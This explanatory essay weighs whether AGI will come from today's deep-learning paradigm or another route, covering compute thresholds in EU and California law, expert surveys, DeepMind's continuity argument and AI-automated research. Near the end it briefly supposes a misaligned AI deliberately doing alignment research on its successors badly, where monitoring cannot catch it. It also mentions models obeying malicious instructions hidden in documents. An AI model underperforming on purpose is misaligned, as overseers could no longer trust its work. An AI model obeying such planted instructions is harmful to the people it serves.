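Lawmakers face the same problem when they must decide which models to regulate before anyone knows what the models can do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement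 learning. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Computation is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, but it tracks capability only while methods stay roughly the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training becomes about 3 to 6 times more efficient each year. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, it would take only 10²⁵ in about two years at the lower rate, or in about 15 months at the higher rate. Developers of later models with the same ability could then fall outside both thresholds.

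A change of route could have this effect all at once. A new architecture with the 352-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the transformer would reduce 10²⁶ operations to about 3 × 10²³. Byrnes's brain-like AGI is a more extreme case, because he guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train it. Such a card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would take about 3,000 years to reach the European threshold.

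A count of training operations doesn't include the computation a model uses to reason when someone uses it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, but much of that benefit depends on how long the model thinks during use.

Research on scaling is somewhat reassuring for lawmakers, however. If the most important algorithms work best in very large training runs, as the transformer seems to, they will mainly benefit developers who are already above the thresholds. The thresholds would fail most badly if good algorithms worked well at small scale, as Byrnes expects them to.

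Both laws allow some correction. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and it can change the threshold. SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Regulators can use these powers only if someone tests smaller models, and the thresholds alone give the developers of those models no reason to test them.

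## How likely is it that AGI will come by another route?

The more likely a change of route is, the less we should rely on laws, forecasts and safety plans built around today's systems. Several groups of experts have answered similar questions, but the best-known surveys didn't ask how likely each route is to reach AGI first. Researchers at Google DeepMind have published a detailed argument that the current paradigm will continue.

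### What experts have said about routes

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked 549 people which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options, including these:

| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
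|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Methods discovered by studying how brains compute | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets together produced today's language models, but each got fewer votes than cognitive science. So the respondents weren't especially good at picking the approach that would soon become dominant.

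Whole brain emulation was the only option on which the groups differed significantly. At AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, 46% of the 72 respondents chose it. None of the 29 respondents from the group of most-cited AI authors did, but even if those 29 had been a random sample of leading researchers, the true share could have been as high as 10%.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a larger survey for a report it published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students and 67% worked mainly in academia. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

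The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only about 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment). People with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose the AGI questions.

News reports also changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said it was about large language models, while Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* said it was about whether neural networks alone would be enough. These are different claims, because someone could doubt that larger versions of the methods of early 2025 would reach AGI but still expect an improved language model to do it.

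Other answers in the AAAI survey suggest which alternatives respondents had in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Simulated evolution had less support, with only 35% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI considering it a promising route.

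*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports the survey that comes closest to asking for the odds of each route. In early 2025, 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, estimated which kind of computer system would be the first "digital mind", which the paper defines as a system capable of subjective experience.

| Kind of system | Chance that it could have experiences in principle (median) | Chance that it will be the first digital mind (median) | Chance that it will be the first digital mind (average) |
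|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% | 18.0% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum systems | 85% | 10% | 12.2% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% | 24.5% |

If we assume that somebody does create a digital mind, the averages imply that machine learning has about a 61% chance of producing the first one:

47.1 ÷ (47.1 + 18.0 + 12.2) ≈ 61%

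The figure for machine learning should probably be higher for AGI. A respondent who was sure that the first AGI would be a language model, but also that no language model could feel anything, would have given machine learning no chance of producing the first digital mind. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to have experiences, so a question about experience favors them. They scored low for coming first because of practical problems. Some respondents pointed out that large brain simulation projects had failed to meet their goals and that investors now prefer machine learning.

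All these answers are from before April 2025, and experts can change their minds quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys a year apart, the median date researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

### DeepMind's argument for continuity

Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on the assumption that the current paradigm, broadly defined as using learning and search to turn computation and data into capability, will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. They consider the objections that progress will slow to a crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm and that a new paradigm will replace this one. They answer the first objection with the first three claims in the table and the second with the other three.

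| Claim | Main support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computation, data and better algorithms have driven AI's long-run progress | General methods that use a lot of computation overtook specialised ones in chess, Go, speech and vision | Some methods have benefited much more than others |
| 2. All three can plausibly keep growing at past rates until 2030 | One study found no technical barrier to a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's | Somebody has to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars |
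| 3. This growth will keep making AI more capable | It has done so until now | A record of success doesn't guarantee more |
| 4. The current paradigm has a head start in money and expertise | Companies have built data centres for it, and a large workforce has trained in its methods | Some of the equipment and skills would also suit a new kind of deep learning |
| 5. While progress continues, people have less reason to fund alternatives | Alternatives are riskier and take longer to pay off | As training gets more expensive, a cheaper method becomes more attractive |
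| 6. No mature alternative shows similar promise | Shah and colleagues know of none that comes close | They accept that history has many paradigm shifts and that they may have missed something |

The second claim depends on a simple extrapolation. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Seven years of growth at that rate, from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2030, gives

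4⁷ ≈ 16,000

Shah and colleagues cite a study which concluded that power, chips, data and communication delays probably wouldn't prevent this.

The fourth claim is a good reason to expect continuity in the broad sense but a weaker reason to expect it in the narrow sense. A company that replaced its language model with a planner like LeCun's could still train it on the same chips and employ many of the same engineers. A data centre full of conventional chips would be much harder to reuse for analogue computing.

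If Shah and colleagues are wrong because progress stalls, they expect much of their research to become less relevant but also less necessary, because the dangerous systems won't arrive. If a new paradigm takes over instead, they say many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will "need to fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

This is because they assume that developers will train future systems with a signal that indicates whether an action was good or bad. Much of their plan is about keeping this signal accurate once AI is more capable than the people judging it, partly by having other AI systems help them judge. Building a brain emulation doesn't require such a signal, so better signals would do little to make an emulation safe. Limiting what an AI can access and monitoring what it does would probably still help.

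They give another example that doesn't require a new learning method. Their plans for preventing misuse assume that dangerous abilities will appear in large models made by a few companies, which can add safeguards. If the abilities instead came from combining many easily reproduced parts, someone could rebuild a part without its safeguards.

### How the majority and DeepMind can both be right

Most of the ways AGI could arrive are compatible with both DeepMind's position and that of the 76% in the AAAI survey, although the two seem to disagree. The survey asked about scaling up current approaches, while Shah and colleagues at DeepMind count algorithmic innovation as part of the current paradigm.

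| What happens | Is the AAAI majority right? | Is DeepMind right? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of the systems of early 2025 become AGI | No | Yes |
| Language models become AGI after developers add memory and continual learning | Yes | Yes |
| A planner with a learned world model becomes the first AGI | Yes | Yes |
| Progress stalls well short of AGI | Yes | No |
| A brain emulation becomes the first AGI | Yes | No |

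The weaknesses that led researchers to doubt current approaches also fit this reading. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI report found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, and lacked human-like memory of past events. Genewein and colleagues give a similar list but count continual learning and better memory as additions to the current paradigm.

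Symbolic AI is harder to assess because people disagree about what it includes. Scientific American describes AlphaGo, which beat a Go grandmaster, as a neural network that helps a symbolic program search through possible moves. Shah and colleagues use the same program as an example of the current paradigm. Scientific American also counts systems as partly symbolic if a language model writes Python code to solve a problem, which today's AI agents routinely do. By that standard, the mixture that many AAAI respondents wanted already exists.

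It would be a much bigger change if AGI needed people to write down most of its knowledge. The Cyc project has been trying this since 1984 and now has more than 25 million statements, such as "a daughter is a child". If something like Cyc became the core of the first AGI, DeepMind's assumption would be wrong.

### The case for a new approach

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known advocate of another route. He left Meta in 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to build world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. Others have made the same move. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how Louis Castricato abandoned his doctoral research on language models after concluding that the fundamental work was finished and "now it's just applications".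 Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, argues that world models learn about space, time and physical forces in a way that models of text don't.

A chapter of the AAAI report gives the reasoning for this. A system that only reads text or watches video learns which things go together, but it can't find out what would happen if it acted. For example, it could learn that a barometer's needle falls before a storm. An agent that could push the needle down would discover that this doesn't cause a storm.

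This is a good argument against learning only from text, but language models no longer do that. A coding agent changes a program, runs it and sees what breaks, and developers use the results to train the agent. The agent has little experience of the physical world, so the argument is stronger for robotics than for mathematics or programming. According to the chapter, a body also isn't strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

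Richard Sutton wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience, but he still thinks computation matters. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods which use computation for search and learning have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Shah and colleagues cite it in support of their first claim. So Sutton's arguments support continuity in the broad sense, even though he wants a change in the narrow sense.

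Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, would rather combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Some experiments support him. Jiayuan Mao built a system that uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. Scientific American reports how much training data this saved:

| System | Training examples | Accuracy |
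|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 700,000 | 99% |
| Neural network with a symbolic program | 70,000 | 99% |
| Neural network with a symbolic program | 7,000 | 92% |

This is an impressive saving, but the task's concepts and rules are easy to write down. Writing rules for "people love their children", which is usually true but has exceptions, is much harder. Sutton thinks that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake, and LeCun has called symbolic methods incompatible with the way neural networks learn. So although the critics of language models agree that something has to change, they disagree about what should replace them.

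They also have much less money. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the funding of AMI Labs at $1.03 billion. That is a lot for a new company, but O'Brien writes that investors are committing trillions of dollars to the leading chatbot developers. In the earlier model, each route's rate of success rises with effort and falls with difficulty. If alternatives received 1% of the total effort, they would have to be 99 times easier than the current route to have an even chance of getting to AGI first. That might be too pessimistic about the alternatives, because much of the money for chatbots pays for serving customers, and the large companies also do research on world models.

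The alternatives have few general results so far. LeCun's preferred design learns to predict a compressed description of what comes next, rather than every pixel or word. Tech Times reports that papers from his circle in May 2026 gave this objective some theoretical support but found that current models were still brittle. In September, an AMI Labs vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). World Labs had a working product that generates environments for games, film effects and robotics, but it looked more like a set of demonstrations than a finished tool.

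### What existing methods achieved in the meantime

While these companies were getting started, language models and the agents built on them kept improving. By late 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems had proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

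Many of the AAAI respondents would probably not have expected this from the methods of early 2025, and in a sense they were right, because developers changed those methods by using far more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. This was the kind of change that Genewein and colleagues call an evolution, since developers did not have to replace the neural network or stop pretraining on human text.

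François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Critics saw this as a basic weakness of language models, and Shah and colleagues expected it to remain one for some time. They cited ARC-AGI when they decided not to plan for goal drift, in which an AI learns so much while in use that its goals change. Later models from the same paradigm have done much better on these tests.

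A safety plan can become outdated even if the paradigm doesn't change. High scores on ARC-AGI don't show that goal drift has become a problem, but Shah and colleagues wrote that developers should keep monitoring the ability the benchmark tests so they would notice if the risk became more plausible.

These results don't prove that existing methods can reach AGI. A computer can check all of the proofs, translations and security flaws, and models are still weaker where success depends on judgement. Genewein and colleagues mention some problems that might require more than additions, such as the tendency to obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. They suggest this tendency could be unavoidable in a system that learned by predicting very varied text.

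On this evidence, the first AGI will probably differ from the narrow recipe of 2025, as most of the experts expected, but will probably still use large-scale learning and search. A brain emulation or a system of hand-written rules looks very unlikely to come first. A system that uses deep learning but doesn't learn from human text, like Dreamer or LeCun's planner, is the hardest case to judge. It fits DeepMind's assumption, so most of the arguments for continuity don't count against it, but many findings about language models might not apply to it.

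### AI that does AI research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could make a change of route more likely. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI could improve AI:

- **Better designs.** AI writes new learning algorithms, network architectures or chip layouts.
- **Better data.** AI produces proofs, programs and worked solutions from which the next model learns.
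- **Better cooperation.** AI agents specialise and divide up work, then use the resources they save to grow the group.

New designs could replace the transformer. New data would reduce the share of training material that comes from people, without changing the design. Better cooperation between AI systems could lead to an AGI made of many systems, even if each one was an ordinary language model.

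Faster research doesn't necessarily favour alternatives, however, because it also speeds up work on the current route. Suppose that existing methods have a 90% chance of reaching AGI first and alternatives have 10%. If AI doubles the speed of both, the odds stay the same and AGI just arrives sooner. If it doubles the speed of existing methods but makes research on alternatives five times as fast, then

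chance that an alternative comes first = (10 × 5) ÷ (10 × 5 + 90 × 2) ≈ 22%

If AI helps existing methods more, the chance falls below 10%.

Automated research could lead to a new route to AGI or favor the current one. AI systems that do research are easy to copy, so a company could assign thousands of them to ideas that no person would risk a career on. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected AI to speed up brain emulation and neuromorphic systems. But automated research works best when a program can score each attempt, and Genewein and colleagues know of no good automatic score for general intelligence. It is much easier to measure whether a small change makes a language model cheaper to train. An early version of a new method may look worse than a mature transformer on every available test, so an AI that selects ideas by their scores might discard it.

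The need for experiments is another limit. If a method's advantage appears only in very large training runs, as much of the transformer's did, even a brilliant AI researcher needs a lot of computing power to discover it. Brain emulation also depends on recordings from living animals, and making those recordings takes time, however clever the people or machines analysing them are.

So far, AI seems to have done more to improve existing methods than to find new ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best, has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved chip circuits. Both make it cheaper to train the kind of network already in use. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much the same kind of research as people for the foreseeable future, though they warn that faster progress could produce new abilities before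 anyone has prepared for them.

A change of route may be more likely after the first AGI than before it. Genewein and colleagues discuss paradigm shifts as one way to get from AGI to superintelligence, and an AGI could do far more research on alternative approaches than people can. We might then learn a lot about the first AGI from studying language models, but much less about its successors.

In that case, it would matter a great deal whether the first AGI was trying to make its successors safe. Shah and colleagues point out that monitoring and access controls can stop a misaligned AI from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best work on aligning the next system. The quality of research is also hard to check, so people might not notice if the AI did it badly on purpose.

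### Signs that the route is changing

Since nobody can predict a paradigm shift reliably, it is useful to decide in advance what evidence would make one more likely.

| Observation | What it would suggest | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving for a long time although training runs keep growing | Existing methods have reached a ceiling, so companies will try others | Progress has been faster since 2024 than before |
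| A new architecture's advantage over transformers grows with the size of the training run | The architecture will change, though perhaps not the data or rewards | New architectures have mostly failed to beat transformers in small trials |
| A system trained without human text learns a wide range of unfamiliar tasks | Human text isn't necessary for AGI | AMI Labs is still doing research, and programs such as AlphaZero are narrow |
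| A leading company moves most of its training budget to a different method | People with private results expect the method to win | Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share, but companies still start by pretraining on text |
| An emulation predicts how a particular mouse will behave | Whole brain emulation is becoming practical | A model of a fly's brain predicts some reflexes but can't learn |
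| AI agents invent a learning method that companies adopt for their largest models | AI research is changing the route | AlphaEvolve's known successes improve existing methods |

Some of these signs would come earlier than others. A mouse emulation would probably come years before a human one, because a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons. Brain-like AGI might give very little warning if Byrnes is right that it could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years.

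The most important evidence may also be private. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The leading companies can best measure this, but they have commercial reasons not to publish the result. They have similar reasons to keep a promising new architecture secret, and might use one for months before anyone outside knew it existed.
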